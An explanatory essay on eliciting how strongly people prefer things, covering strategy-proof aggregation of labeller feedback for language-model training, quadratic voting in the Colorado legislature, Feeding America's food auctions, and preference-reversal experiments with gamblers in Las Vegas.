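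The proof makes the strong assumption that the developer can set each feature of the model's behaviour independently, so that more warmth never means less brevity. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. A labeller who wants more warmth can't turn a negative median positive by claiming a larger weight. If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategy-proof.

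The developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices, and errors in the estimates can let labellers gain a little by lying. The most that a labeller can gain this way shrinks with the square root of the number of labels she provides, so four times as many labels halve it. Labellers may still find it worthwhile to overstate their weights in the direction they really favour, to stop an estimation error from reversing that direction. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this exaggeration does no harm.

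This method again loses information about strength. A median weight is positive when most labellers want more of the feature, so with accurate estimates the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. They argue that, for a broad class of distributions, total welfare nevertheless approaches the best possible level as labellers and labels multiply, because the median weight approaches the average weight. The result fails when opinions are lopsided. This can happen when a minority cares a great deal, which is when a developer would most want to know about strength. Suppose that eight labellers in ten give a feature a weight of −1 and the other two give it +10. The average weight is +1.2, so the feature is worth having, but the median is −1. With a thousand labellers in the same proportions, the median would still be −1.

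It also needs many labels from every labeller, covering poor behaviour as well as good, because a labeller who lies might steer the model towards any behaviour. When each labeller provides only a few labels, adding more labellers can make the estimates of the median worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues give proofs but no experiments.

### Collecting only the direction

A simpler approach is to ask labellers only which answer is better and count the votes. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that this is strategy-proof if two conditions hold. First, each labeller votes for one of two answers to each prompt, and the rule settles each prompt separately, so that an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely. Second, a labeller's welfare is the sum of her gains and losses on each prompt. The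 proof for two options then applies to each prompt in turn, and a false vote can only hurt her.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary training on pooled labels can come close to such a rule. The fitted model behaves as if it drew a random labeller for each prompt and gave the answer she would choose. They assume that labellers always pick the answer they prefer, that users bring the same choices the labellers saw, and that the model picks between answers with the probabilities the fitted scores imply. The result that existing methods are open to manipulation holds under different conditions, so the two findings are compatible.

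If one of these conditions fails, the incentive to misreport can return. Labellers who sometimes waver gain influence by always choosing the answer they usually prefer, as when a 73% choice becomes 100%. The last condition matters too, because developers usually train a model to produce the answers with the highest scores. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of research on learned decision rules, note that training on pooled comparisons can amount to a Borda count, in which an answer gets a point each time a labeller prefers it to another answer.

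Suppose that three labellers compare four answers, P, Q, R and S. Two of them rank Q first, then P, R and S. The other ranks P first, then Q, R and S. If she is honest, Q beats P by 8 points to 7. But if she says that she prefers R and S to Q, Q falls to 6 points and P wins. She can change the winner without openly exaggerating, by making two false comparisons between Q and answers that were never going to win. Under the conditions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, those false votes would hurt her, because the model would sometimes have to choose between Q and R for a real user and would be more likely to choose R, which she likes less than Q.

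Counting directions has the same weakness as the median. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care strongly and most people mildly prefer the opposite. To see how often this matters, they fitted weights to people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 people. In all four, the strategy-proof rule lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on the direction and differed in strength. These results are encouraging for those four questions, but the weights came from choices people made with little reason to lie. They also measured strength by how consistently people chose, and as with the spelling mistake, consistency may not show how much an issue matters to people.

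### Paying for the truth

Payments can make it worthwhile to report strength honestly. The classic scheme is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each person pays for the loss that her report causes the others. In the garden, Ana reports 9 and plan A wins. Without her, Ben and Cam would have had plan B, worth 6 to them in total, so she pays 6 and is still 3 better off. If Ben reports 7 instead of his true 3, plan B wins. Without him, plan A would have won by 9 to 3, so his report causes the others a loss of 6. He pays 6 for a plan worth 3 to him, which leaves him 3 worse off than if he had reported honestly.

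Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapted this to groups that share one language model, such as hospitals in the same city. They prove that without payments, a group can usually gain by reporting a more extreme preference than it has, for example by understating the value of the answers it likes least. The payments make honest reporting each group's best strategy, whatever the other groups do.

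The researchers tested the scheme with Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, and two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. They programmed one group to overstate its size or to report a more extreme preference. Both tactics gave the group a model it liked better, but once it had to pay, the payment outweighed the gain, so an honest report left it best off in every setting shown.

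The scheme requires groups to value the model in money and to be able to pay. If a dollar means less to a rich hospital than to a poor one, total welfare measured in dollars will favour the rich one. The scheme also requires an extra training run for each group, to find out how well off the other groups would have been without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing models saved during the main run avoids extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but the provider may sometimes have to pay the groups.

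Labellers usually receive payments rather than make them. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose paying labellers according to their agreement with one another, to reward effort as well as honesty. They say they hope to prove the scheme's guarantees, so it is still a proposal. The payment would also have to be worth more to a labeller than the chance to steer the model. Agreement is a better guide to honesty when there is a right answer than when people want different things.

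### "Much better" and "slightly better"

Some developers already collect free reports of strength. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta asked labellers whether their preferred answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta used these grades to set a margin in training the reward model. Ordinary training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other answer's. With a margin, training keeps pushing hard until the gap between the scores is larger, and higher grades get larger margins.

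A labeller who wants more influence can therefore choose the top grade every time with one click. If two answers start with equal scores and the top grade carries a margin of 1, her label pushes the scores apart about 46% harder than a label without a margin. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta used only the pairs that labellers had graded "better" or "significantly better", so an honest "slightly better" had no influence. A developer could limit how many top grades each person may give, which would turn the grades into a budget.

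Labellers could exaggerate in this way, but it is much less certain that they do. Nearly all the results in this area are theorems and simulations, and in Sun and colleagues' experiment the researchers wrote the false reports themselves. An and Du still list strategic manipulation among the open problems. Paid labellers usually follow written instructions, and most have little personal stake in how the model answers, so hurried or careless labels are probably more common than exaggerated ones.

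People who do have a stake may behave differently. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch, after a group of users deliberately got it to post abusive messages. These users were not grading answers, so the episode is not evidence about exaggerated ratings, but it shows that some people will make an effort to steer a system that learns from them.

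## Spending a fixed budget of influence: Colorado legislators and American food banks

Legislators have more at stake in a ranking than most paid labellers do. In spring 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives had about $40 million to spend on new laws, but more than 100 bills needed funding, at a total cost of over $120 million. The Colorado Sun described how the Democratic caucus chose among them.

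The year before, each House Democrat had cast one vote apiece for the 15 bills she thought deserved money, so her favourite counted no more than her fifteenth choice. Chris Hansen, the representative who organised the vote, said this produced a "big blob" of bills with about the same number of votes. For 2019 Hansen turned to quadratic voting, on the advice of Glen Weyl, a Microsoft economist who had helped develop it.

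### A hundred tokens and 107 bills

According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, each of the 41 Democrats received 100 tokens and a list of 107 bills. Votes required the same number of tokens as in the survey version, so casting ten votes on one bill used all 100. Nobody had enough tokens to vote on every bill. Members voted anonymously on a computer, some in their own offices.

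Nobody spent all 100 tokens on one bill, and many members spread theirs thinly because the first votes on a bill took few tokens. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin with 60 votes, about one and a half per member. Health care bills took five of the top ten places.

Party leaders treated the result as advice. They combined it with a list from the Senate, where Democrats had ranked their favourite bills, and found money for more than 40 bills, partly by trimming the cost of lower priorities. They also funded some bills that had done badly in both chambers, such as an overhaul of sales tax collection. Hansen said many of the bills would have received money under any procedure, and that the new information was how strongly members felt. Rachel Zenzinger, who held the equivalent post in the Senate, thought ranking had led to a similar outcome with less trouble.

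The vote produced a clear order, which the 2018 method had not, but it is harder to say whether that order was right. The two chambers had different members, so comparing their lists can't show whether credits did better than rankings. Nobody checked members' votes against a separate measure of how much they cared, as Cavaillé and colleagues did with donations and letters. The case for trusting the votes therefore depends heavily on the theory behind how many credits each vote takes.

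### Why the price is the square

That theory originally involved real money. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, object that majority rule gives everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome, however much they have at stake. In their scheme, people buy votes, and the organiser shares the proceeds among the voters.

Suppose that a voter would gain u dollars if her side won, and that each extra vote has a chance p of deciding the result. Buying v votes then brings her p × u × v dollars on average and costs her v² dollars. The cost of one more vote rises with the number she already has, at a rate of 2v. She therefore keeps buying until

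2v = p × u, which gives v = p × u / 2

If her side's victory is worth $1,000 to her and p is 1%, each vote is worth $10 to her. Her successive votes cost $1, $3, $5, $7, $9 and $11, so she buys five. Someone who would gain $600 gets $6 from each vote and buys three, because the fourth costs $7. Their votes are in the same 5 to 3 ratio as their gains. If everyone faces the same p, the side with the larger total gain therefore gets more votes and wins.

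A flat price doesn't do this. At $8 a vote, the $1,000 voter gains $2 from every vote, so she buys as many as she can afford or until the result is practically certain. The $600 voter buys none. Someone with $10,000 at stake behaves like the $1,000 voter, so you can tell from the votes who is above the threshold and who is rich, but not how much anyone cares.

If the price rises too fast, strong preferences instead get too little weight. When v votes cost v³ dollars, a voter stops at 3v² = p × u, so someone who cares four times as much buys only twice as many votes. Votes are proportional to strength of preference only when their total cost rises with the square of their number. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main theorem, in which Steven Lalley and Weyl proved that if voters agree on the chance that an extra vote will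 be decisive, the quadratic price is the only one that leads to the choice with the highest total welfare.

Total welfare here is measured in dollars, so rich voters have the same advantage that rich hospitals had under the payment scheme for language models. To remove this advantage, Posner and the legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed in 2017 giving everyone the same number of credits to divide among several decisions. The Colorado caucus used this version.

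### What a credit is worth

Credits are useless outside the vote, so a voter pays for extra votes on one issue with votes on others. Suppose that a legislator has 49 credits and three bills to vote on. She cares about them with strengths 6, 3 and 2, and each vote has the same chance of being decisive on every bill. She wants to make

6 × v1 + 3 × v2 + 2 × v3

as large as possible without spending more than 49 credits.

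If she already has v votes on a bill, one more costs about 2v credits. Each extra credit therefore gains her about 6/(2v1) on the first bill, 3/(2v2) on the second and 2/(2v3) on the third. If these differ, she can do better by moving a credit to the bill where it gains her the most. They are equal when her votes are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 2, and casting 6, 3 and 2 votes costs 36 + 9 + 4 = 49 credits.

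| Votes on the three bills | Credits spent | Strength × votes, added up |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 2 | 49 | 49 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 48 | 44 |
| 7, 0, 0 | 49 | 42 |

A colleague whose strengths are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 also casts 6, 3 and 2 votes, because every total in the last column shrinks to a tenth and the order stays the same. He cares a tenth as much about everything but has the same influence. If the two were buying votes with money, and a dollar meant the same to both, he would buy a tenth as many.

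As in the survey, credits can therefore be used to compare how much one person cares about different issues, but not how much different people care. In effect, the method rescales the strengths of each person's preferences so that their squares add up to the same number for everybody. Like giving everybody a range from 0 to 100, this is an assumption about how much each person's concerns should count. It may suit a caucus, whose members expect equal influence, but it works much less well for a decision that affects a few people severely and others hardly at all.

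### Safe bills and crowded lists

The legislator's votes are proportional to the strength of her preferences only if her votes have the same chance of mattering on each bill. If the first bill looks certain to pass, votes on it are wasted, so she will spend her 49 credits on the other two, casting votes in the ratio 3 to 2, or about 5.8 and 3.9. Her ballot would then show no votes on the bill she cares about most, and a reader would wrongly conclude that she is indifferent to it.

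Something like this probably happened in Colorado. Two of the session's most important proposals received few votes. One asked the state's voters to legalise sports betting, and the other asked them to give up certain tax refunds permanently. According to Hansen, his colleagues knew both would get funding wherever they ranked, so they saved their tokens. The leaders knew this too, so the low vote counts did little harm. A system that automatically funded bills in order of their votes would have dropped both proposals unless members had learned to vote for them.

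Whoever draws up the list of issues also has influence. Suppose that an opponent of the legislator's first bill adds a fourth proposal, which she opposes with a strength of 6, as strongly as she feels about the first bill. She then does best to cast about 4.6 votes on each of these two issues, 2.3 on the second bill and 1.5 on the third. Her feelings about the first bill haven't changed, but she has lost almost a quarter of her influence over it, whether or not the new proposal passes.

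Splitting a bill can have the reverse effect. If the leadership divides the first bill into halves, each worth 3 to her, she casts about 3.8 votes on each half and 3.8 on the second bill, which used to get 3. The same number of votes uses less of her budget when split between two bills than when cast on one, so supporters of a measure that comes in several parts can give it more total support than supporters of an equally valuable measure that comes in one.

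### Pacts and false identities

Legislators also have a reason to trade votes, because each extra vote on a bill takes more credits than the last. Suppose one legislator wants to cast 8 votes for a housing bill and another wants to cast 8 for an airport bill. Each would spend 64 credits. If each agrees to cast 4 votes for each bill, both bills still get 8 votes, but each member spends only 16 + 16 = 32 credits. If each member splits all 64 credits evenly between the two bills, each bill gets about 11.3 votes, an increase of 41%. Ten members who made the same pact for ten bills could more than triple the votes for each.

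Georgescu and colleagues call collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting, with or without a budget. Weyl had earlier assumed that members of a coalition care about its joint gain, in which case they should all cast the same number of votes on a given issue. Georgescu and colleagues point out that selfish members would join only if the pact left none of them worse off, a condition that the trade between the housing and airport supporters meets.

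Weyl's main reply is that members have a reason to break such pacts. Once the housing supporter has promised 4 votes for the airport bill, her partner can secretly spend the 16 credits he promised to housing on the airport, which gives him 5.7 airport votes instead of 4. Secret ballots make it impossible to check who kept their word, and Posner and Weyl would add a legal ban on collusion. They also argue that ordinary elections suffer from pacts, and that other schemes for weighing how strongly people feel are more vulnerable to them. Under the payment scheme in the garden example, if Ben and Cam both claim that plan B is worth 100 to them, plan B wins and neither pays anything, because either claim alone would beat Ana's 9. With quadratic prices, they would have to pay for every vote.

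These replies work better for strangers than for a caucus. Legislators see each other every day, trade favours on other matters and can punish a colleague they catch breaking a promise.

Someone who can pose as several people gets a similar discount. If votes cost money, 8 votes cost $64 from one account but $16 from four accounts that cast 2 each. If everyone receives credits, each false account brings a new budget. This is a problem for online votes but not for a caucus of 41 people who know one another. One person, one vote also fails if people can vote more than once, so any open vote needs some check on identity.

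Voters can also misjudge how likely they are to be decisive. The $1,000 voter who thinks p is 2% rather than 1% buys 10 votes instead of 5, as if she had $2,000 at stake. Weyl argues that such mistakes do little damage if they are equally common on both sides, because they inflate both totals. They can change the outcome if they are linked to people's opinions, for example when supporters believe the vote is close while opponents think they have already won. With credits, a voter who overestimates her chance of being decisive to the same degree on every issue still casts the same votes as she would with correct estimates, because only the differences between issues affect how she divides her budget.

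The guarantees that Lalley and Weyl proved are also strongest for large electorates, in which no single voter's purchases change the odds by much, and only 41 people voted in Colorado. Their theory covers votes that accept or reject each proposal separately, whereas the Colorado legislators were competing for places above a funding line. A token was therefore worth most on a bill that seemed likely to land near the line.

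### How the practice ended in Colorado

The caucus liked the method enough to repeat it. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, a history by RadicalxChange, the non-profit that supplied the later software, records that Democrats in both chambers used the method in 2021 and Senate Republicans joined in 2022. State agencies also tried it, for instance to set their yearly goals.

As the ranking became routine, people began to lobby over it. Kerry Donovan, a Democratic senator, proposed spending $3 million a year to investigate the causes of wildfires. Her bill passed the Senate unanimously in 2022, then died in the House without another hearing. In *A secret ballot system at Colorado's statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022), a report by the public radio station KUNC, she blamed a low score in the anonymous ranking. She also said that lobbyists knew when the ranking vote would take place and sent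 members personal emails just before it, urging them to prioritize particular bills.

Hansen, by then a senator, said that anonymity protected members from pressure and revealed their real preferences. He also said that the results "highly correlate" with which bills pass, according to KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023). That correlation doesn't show that the ranking affects the outcome, since popular bills would do well under any system. In 2023, Democrats each had 99 credits to rank 140 bills, and a law creating an "In God We Trust" licence plate passed despite coming near the bottom.

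A conservative group and a local resident sued. In January 2024 a Denver District Court judge ruled that the ranking broke the state's open meetings law (*Order Re: Determination of Questions of Law*, 2024). RadicalxChange had emailed a private link to each member, added up the votes and destroyed the individual ballots. The judge found that this amounted to a meeting and a secret ballot. He also found that the public had a right to know how its representatives ranked bills, partly because the rankings could reveal "trading relationships" between legislators. He described quadratic voting as useful and lawful if legislators use it openly.

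In April 2024 the Democrats used a Google form instead of trying an open version. Members picked a limited number of favourite bills in each of three categories, and the Democrats published each member's choices by name. According to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024), more than 200 proposals were competing for about $25 million. Much like the 15 votes of 2018, the new form shows which bills a member supports but not how strongly.

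The ruling exposed a conflict between secrecy and accountability that the theory doesn't resolve. Secret ballots make pacts hard to enforce, because partners can't check how each other voted, but they also keep voters from holding their representatives to account. With an open ballot, voters can see what a legislator did, but so can her partners in a pact. She also has a reason to put extra credits on bills that look good to her constituents, whatever she thinks of the bills.

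### One extra vote on four California propositions

The economist Alessandra Casella had earlier suggested a simpler kind of budget, called storable votes. Each voter receives one vote per decision but can save votes from decisions that matter little to her and use them on others. In one variant, each voter casts one vote on every issue and can add a bonus vote to any one of them.

A legislator with strengths 6, 3 and 2 would put her bonus vote on the first bill, and so would a colleague with strengths 6, 5 and 5, who cares almost equally about all three. The bonus vote shows which bill each legislator cares about most, but not by how much. Under quadratic voting with 49 credits, the second legislator would cast about 4.5, 3.8 and 3.8 votes. Storable votes are easier to explain, though, because voters don't need to understand squares.

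Casella and Luis Sanchez (2019) compared the two systems in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*. They surveyed two samples of California residents about four initiatives that campaigners had prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. The result of a single election can depend on luck, so they drew voters at random from their samples to simulate 10,000 sets of elections for each system, and compared the results with those of a majority vote.

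Both systems sometimes let a minority with strong views defeat a majority with weak ones, and on average they led to higher welfare than majority voting. Quadratic voting produced more minority victories and the larger average gain, but it also more often let a minority win when the majority had more at stake in total. The results held when the researchers assumed that people followed simple rules of thumb instead of calculating their best votes.

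The comparison therefore favours quadratic voting on average, and storable votes for anyone who worries most about a minority winning undeservedly. Casella and Sanchez had to rely on respondents' own reports of how strongly they felt. As in the surveys described earlier, the answers did not affect any real decision, so respondents had no reason to make pacts or to hold back votes from a proposition that was safe without them.

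### Food banks and their own currency

Feeding America, a national charity, distributes food from large donors to more than 200 food banks around the United States, which pass it on to local pantries and kitchens. Until 2005 it used a queue, ordered by how much food each food bank had received relative to the number of poor people it served. When a truckload came in, staff offered it to the food bank at the top, which had a few hours to accept it and arrange transport. If it declined, they offered the load to the next one.

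The queue took account of need but barely of the kind of food needed. It measured food by weight, so a pound of crisps counted the same as a pound of cereal. Food banks also get food from local farms and shops, and head office didn't know what they already had, so a food bank in a potato-growing area could wait its turn and then be offered potatoes.

Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design the replacement. Every food bank now has an account in "shares", a currency that it can spend only on food from the network. Food banks place sealed bids in auctions held twice a day, and the highest bidder wins the load and pays its bid. Each night, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares, giving more to food banks that serve more poor people. Food banks can save shares, and small ones can borrow them or bid jointly for a truckload too big for one of them. Some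 of the people running food banks distrusted the idea at first, including a member of the design committee who told the others that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets.

Prices soon showed large differences in value that counting pounds had hidden. Cereal and pasta sold for many times as much per pound as fresh vegetables, which spoil quickly and which many food banks could get locally. Some loads had negative prices, meaning that Feeding America gave a food bank shares to collect food that a donor needed to get rid of.

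In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast estimated that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, just by altering which food banks received which food. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Food banks also got their food from much closer, and donations grew by more than 100 million pounds. The 21% estimate assumes that bids reflect what food is worth to the people who eat it. Some of the growth in donations may have had other causes, since it was measured by comparing amounts over time. Still, the food banks' choices changed a great deal as soon as they could express how much they wanted a load, which is hard to explain unless the queue had been sending food to the wrong places.

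Shares have a flat price, which led to all-or-nothing spending in a vote. Food banks instead spread their shares across different goods, because each keeps what it buys and a food bank with one truckload of cereal wants a second much less. In a vote, everybody gets the same result, and each extra vote is worth as much as the one before it as long as its chance of being decisive stays the same.

The auction also separates two questions that an AI developer would have to answer. Bids decide which food each food bank gets, while the formula for handing out shares decides how much weight each food bank's needs get relative to the others'. No auction could answer the second question, and Feeding America settles it openly, using figures that the food banks can't change by bidding. Georgescu and colleagues suggest using fixed budgets in a similar way for software agents that have to share resources.

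### Why many decisions are easier than one

Ana's claim to care a great deal meant nothing when there was one garden to plan, because she gave up nothing by making it. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that the problem nearly disappears when the same people face many similar decisions. Their solution limits how often each person may make each claim, without using money or credits.

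Suppose that Ana and Ben disagree about every one of a long series of garden decisions. For each of them, one decision in five is important, and getting their way on it is worth 9. Getting their way on any other decision is worth 1. The person who claims to care more wins, and a coin toss settles ties. If nothing limits their claims, both always say that the decision is important, so a coin toss settles every decision. The winner then gains 2.6 on average (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1).

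Now suppose that each of them must label exactly one decision in five as important. Labelling a decision always raises a person's chance of winning it by 50 percentage points, from 0 to 50% if the other has also labelled it, or from 50% to 100% if not. This is worth 4.5 on an important decision and 0.5 on a minor one, so Ana loses 4 on balance if she moves a label from an important decision to a minor one. When both label honestly, the average gain rises to 3.88, because whenever a decision is important to only one of them, that person wins it.

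In a series of ten decisions, Ana must label exactly two as important. If four are important to her, or none, she has to mislabel some. She mislabels about one decision in ten on average. In a series of a thousand, chance variation is proportionally smaller, and she mislabels only about one in a hundred. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved in general that the loss from people's private information becomes negligible as the number of linked decisions grows.

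The theorems about single decisions still hold, but they cover only reports that affect nothing else. When decisions are linked, labeling one as important leaves fewer labels for the others. People then gain nothing by being dishonest, apart from a small number of forced errors. For example, someone with four important decisions and only two labels can't report all four honestly.

The proof requires decisions to be independent of one another and the designer to know in advance how often each person really cares. If Ana's garden borders the shared one and Ben's doesn't, she may have twice as many important decisions, and a common limit would be too low for her. A limit on labellers' top grades, which Meta could have imposed, would have the same problem. A labeller who received many dangerous answers would run out of top grades, while one with a batch of harmless answers would have more than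 they needed.

### What it costs to exaggerate

If the legislator with 49 credits cast 7 votes instead of 6 for the first bill, she would have no credits left for the other two, and her total in the table would fall from 49 to 42. As in the survey, she would lose nothing by exaggerating if she cared about only one bill, or if the other bills were already safe. Acting as though all her concerns were ten times as large would gain her nothing.

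A food bank that bids too much wins a load it could have done without and has fewer shares for the next one. Because the winner spends the full amount it bid, it is tempted to bid less than the load is worth and hope nobody bids more. Neighbouring food banks could also agree not to compete, though small ones can legitimately do something similar by openly bidding together.

In Colorado, the only distortion the organiser acknowledged was that members saved tokens on bills that looked safe, which understates support for those bills. The final tallies showed that members cast some extra votes for the bills they wanted most, but did not put all their tokens on their own bills. This could reflect either honest enthusiasm or a sponsor's wish to see her name on a law. Nobody has reported members trading tokens, but the ballots were secret and the software provider destroyed them, so an investigator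 would have had little evidence to examine.

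## Prices and choices that disagree: gamblers in a Las Vegas casino

A food bank that pays whatever it bids has a reason to bid less than a load is worth to it. That reason disappears if the bid decides only whether the food bank buys, and something else sets the price. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described such a procedure in 1964, in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*. Economists call it the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, or BDM, and still often use it to measure how much something is worth to a person.

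Suppose a buyer states the highest price she would pay for a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise, she doesn't buy it.

### Why an honest price is best

Let the mug be worth $10 to her. The table shows how much she gains or loses with three stated prices.

| Drawn price | She states $6 | She states $10 (honest) | She states $14 |
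|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| $8 | 0 | +$2 | +$2 |
| $12 | 0 | 0 | −$2 |
| $15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she states $14 and the draw is $12, she has to pay $12 for a mug worth $10 to her, and loses $2. If she states $6 and the draw is $8, she misses a purchase that would have left her $2 better off. Stating $14 instead of $10 changes the outcome only when the draw is between $10 and $14, and then she pays more than the mug is worth to her. Stating $6 changes it only when the draw is between $6 and $10, and then she misses a bargain. So no stated price does better than $10, whatever the draw.

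Overstating her value slightly costs her little, though. Suppose the item is worth $10 to her and the drawn price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $20. If she states $14, she has a one in five chance of a bad purchase, which loses her $2 on average, so the overstatement costs her an average of 40 cents. Stating $11 costs her an average of two and a half cents. The procedure therefore rewards honesty but gives people little incentive to be exact.

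In the selling version, the person already owns the mug and states the lowest price she would accept. She sells at the drawn price if it is at least that high.

BDM is a second-price auction in which the rival bid is a random number. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The highest rival bid plays the same role as BDM's drawn price, so by the same argument each bidder should bid what the object is worth to her. The payment scheme from the garden example is also a second-price auction when only one object is for sale, because the winner's purchase deprives the runner-up of an object worth the runner-up's bid.

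Becker, DeGroot and Marschak mainly wanted to measure utility on the scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern had built from lotteries. Suppose that someone's lowest selling price for an even chance of $0 or $100 is $40. If $0 is at 0 on her scale and $100 is at 100, then $40 is at 50. Her lowest price for an even chance of $40 or $100 is at 75. Each honest price adds a point to the scale, so the experimenter doesn't have to search for the odds that make her indifferent.

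### A game on the balcony of the Four Queens

All of this assumes that a person has one value for a bet and that her price and her choices both reflect it. Laboratory experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave reason to doubt this. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971) reported that students who chose one bet over another often put a higher price on the bet they had turned down.

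Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in downtown Las Vegas, as they describe in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972). The game ran on the casino's balcony for ten weeks, with a computer, a screen, a roulette wheel and a professional dealer. Each player bought 250 chips with their own money and played alone for one to four hours. The 44 people who finished the game played it 53 times in total. Seven were Las Vegas dealers, and others included a mathematician and a sheep rancher.

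The two bets in each pair had the same average payoff, which was 7 chips in one pair. In that pair, the likely bet had ten chances in twelve of winning 9 chips and otherwise lost 3. The long shot had three chances in twelve of winning 91 chips and otherwise lost 21.

In the first half of the game, the player chose between the bets in each of ten such pairs, and in ten pairs of unfavourable bets that were mirror images of the favourable ones. She then played the bets she had chosen. In the second half, she priced all 40 bets one at a time, using the selling version of BDM. She stated a price for the bet, the roulette wheel produced a counter-offer, and she either sold the bet at that offer or played it.

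For the favourable pairs, the two halves of the game gave the following results.

| | Later priced the likely bet higher | Later priced the long shot higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the likely bet | 44 | 185 | 229 |
| Chose the long shot | 25 | 230 | 255 |

Players chose the likely bet in 47% of pairs. In 81% of those cases, the same player later put a higher price on the long shot. When players chose the long shot, they then priced the likely bet higher only 10% of the time.

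Carelessness alone would not produce such a lopsided pattern. If people slipped equally often when choosing and when pricing, reversals in the two directions would be about equally common, but the casino players made 185 in one direction and 25 in the other. The pattern was not due to a few confused players either. Of the 33 who could have made both kinds of reversal with the favourable bets, 28 made the expected kind at a higher rate than the other.

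Casino players might have asked high prices because they like to gamble and wanted to keep their bets and play them. The unfavourable bets are evidence against this, because people with that motive would have offered little to get rid of a bad bet. The players instead offered a great deal to escape the bet with the large possible loss, even after choosing it over its partner. In 76% of the pairs where players had chosen that bet, they later priced it as the worse of the two. This evidence is somewhat weaker, since Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly because the player had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other.

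Lichtenstein and Slovic took the results as evidence against the belief that people decide well when it is worth their while. Players bet real money, and one lost $82.75. But the incentive to state an accurate price was tiny. A player who priced every bet at its average payoff gained 2 chips per bet from the chance to sell it. A player who asked too much to ever sell missed only that gain, which was 10 cents a bet with the 5-cent chips used in most games.

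### Two economists try to remove the effect

If a player chooses the likely bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, a trader could profit from her inconsistency. Suppose she would buy or sell the likely bet for 6 chips and the long shot for 9. The trader sells her the long shot for 9, then offers her the likely bet in exchange for it. She accepts because she prefers the likely bet, and the trader buys it back for 6. She now has no bet and 3 fewer chips, and the trader can start again.

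Economic theory assumes that people don't behave like this. David Grether and Charles Plott, economists at the California Institute of Technology, openly hoped to discredit the psychologists' finding as it applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they considered more than a dozen ways to explain it away and designed their experiments to rule out as many of them as they could.

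The experimenters recruited students from economics and political science classes, partly because psychologists have a reputation for deceiving their subjects, and students who expect a trick may not answer honestly. A typical pair of bets offered 35 chances in 36 to win $4, or 11 chances in 36 to win $16, with a small loss otherwise. Students could say they were indifferent between two bets, so that a forced guess would not count as a preference. Each student made some choices before pricing the bets and the rest afterwards, in case the order mattered. The experimenters paid for only one decision, drawn at random at the end, so that gains or losses during the session would not change students' attitudes to risk.

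One group received a flat payment whatever they answered. When they chose the likely bet, they priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. The group that played for real money did so 70% of the time. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the likely bet higher, was rare in both groups, at 11% and 13%. In a further experiment, Grether and Plott asked some students for the sum that would be exactly as good as the bet, in case asking for a selling price made people haggle. The reversals continued.

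Later theorists have questioned whether real money made people less consistent, since the share of reversals among those who chose the likely bet also depends on how many people in the sample really prefer that bet. But unpaid students going along with a psychologist could no longer explain the effect.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained reversals by the way people work out a price. Someone asked for a price starts from the amount she could win, because that is also in money, and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. She usually adjusts too little, so the long shot, with its 91 chips, ends up overpriced. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. (Starting points cause even more trouble when people put prices on things they will never buy, such as an unspoiled coastline.)

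Another possibility is that people's preferences are circular. A person might prefer the likely bet to the long shot, the long shot to 8 chips for certain, and the 8 chips to the likely bet. Her prices would then be accurate, and the theory would be wrong to assume that she ranks the options consistently.

The reversal could also come from BDM itself. The argument about the mug compares what happens draw by draw, but a person who states a price for a bet faces one big lottery over many possible sale prices and the bet itself. An honest price is therefore best only if she meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing in a third outcome, which people break in the Allais paradox. If she breaks it too, her best answer may differ from what the bet is worth to her.

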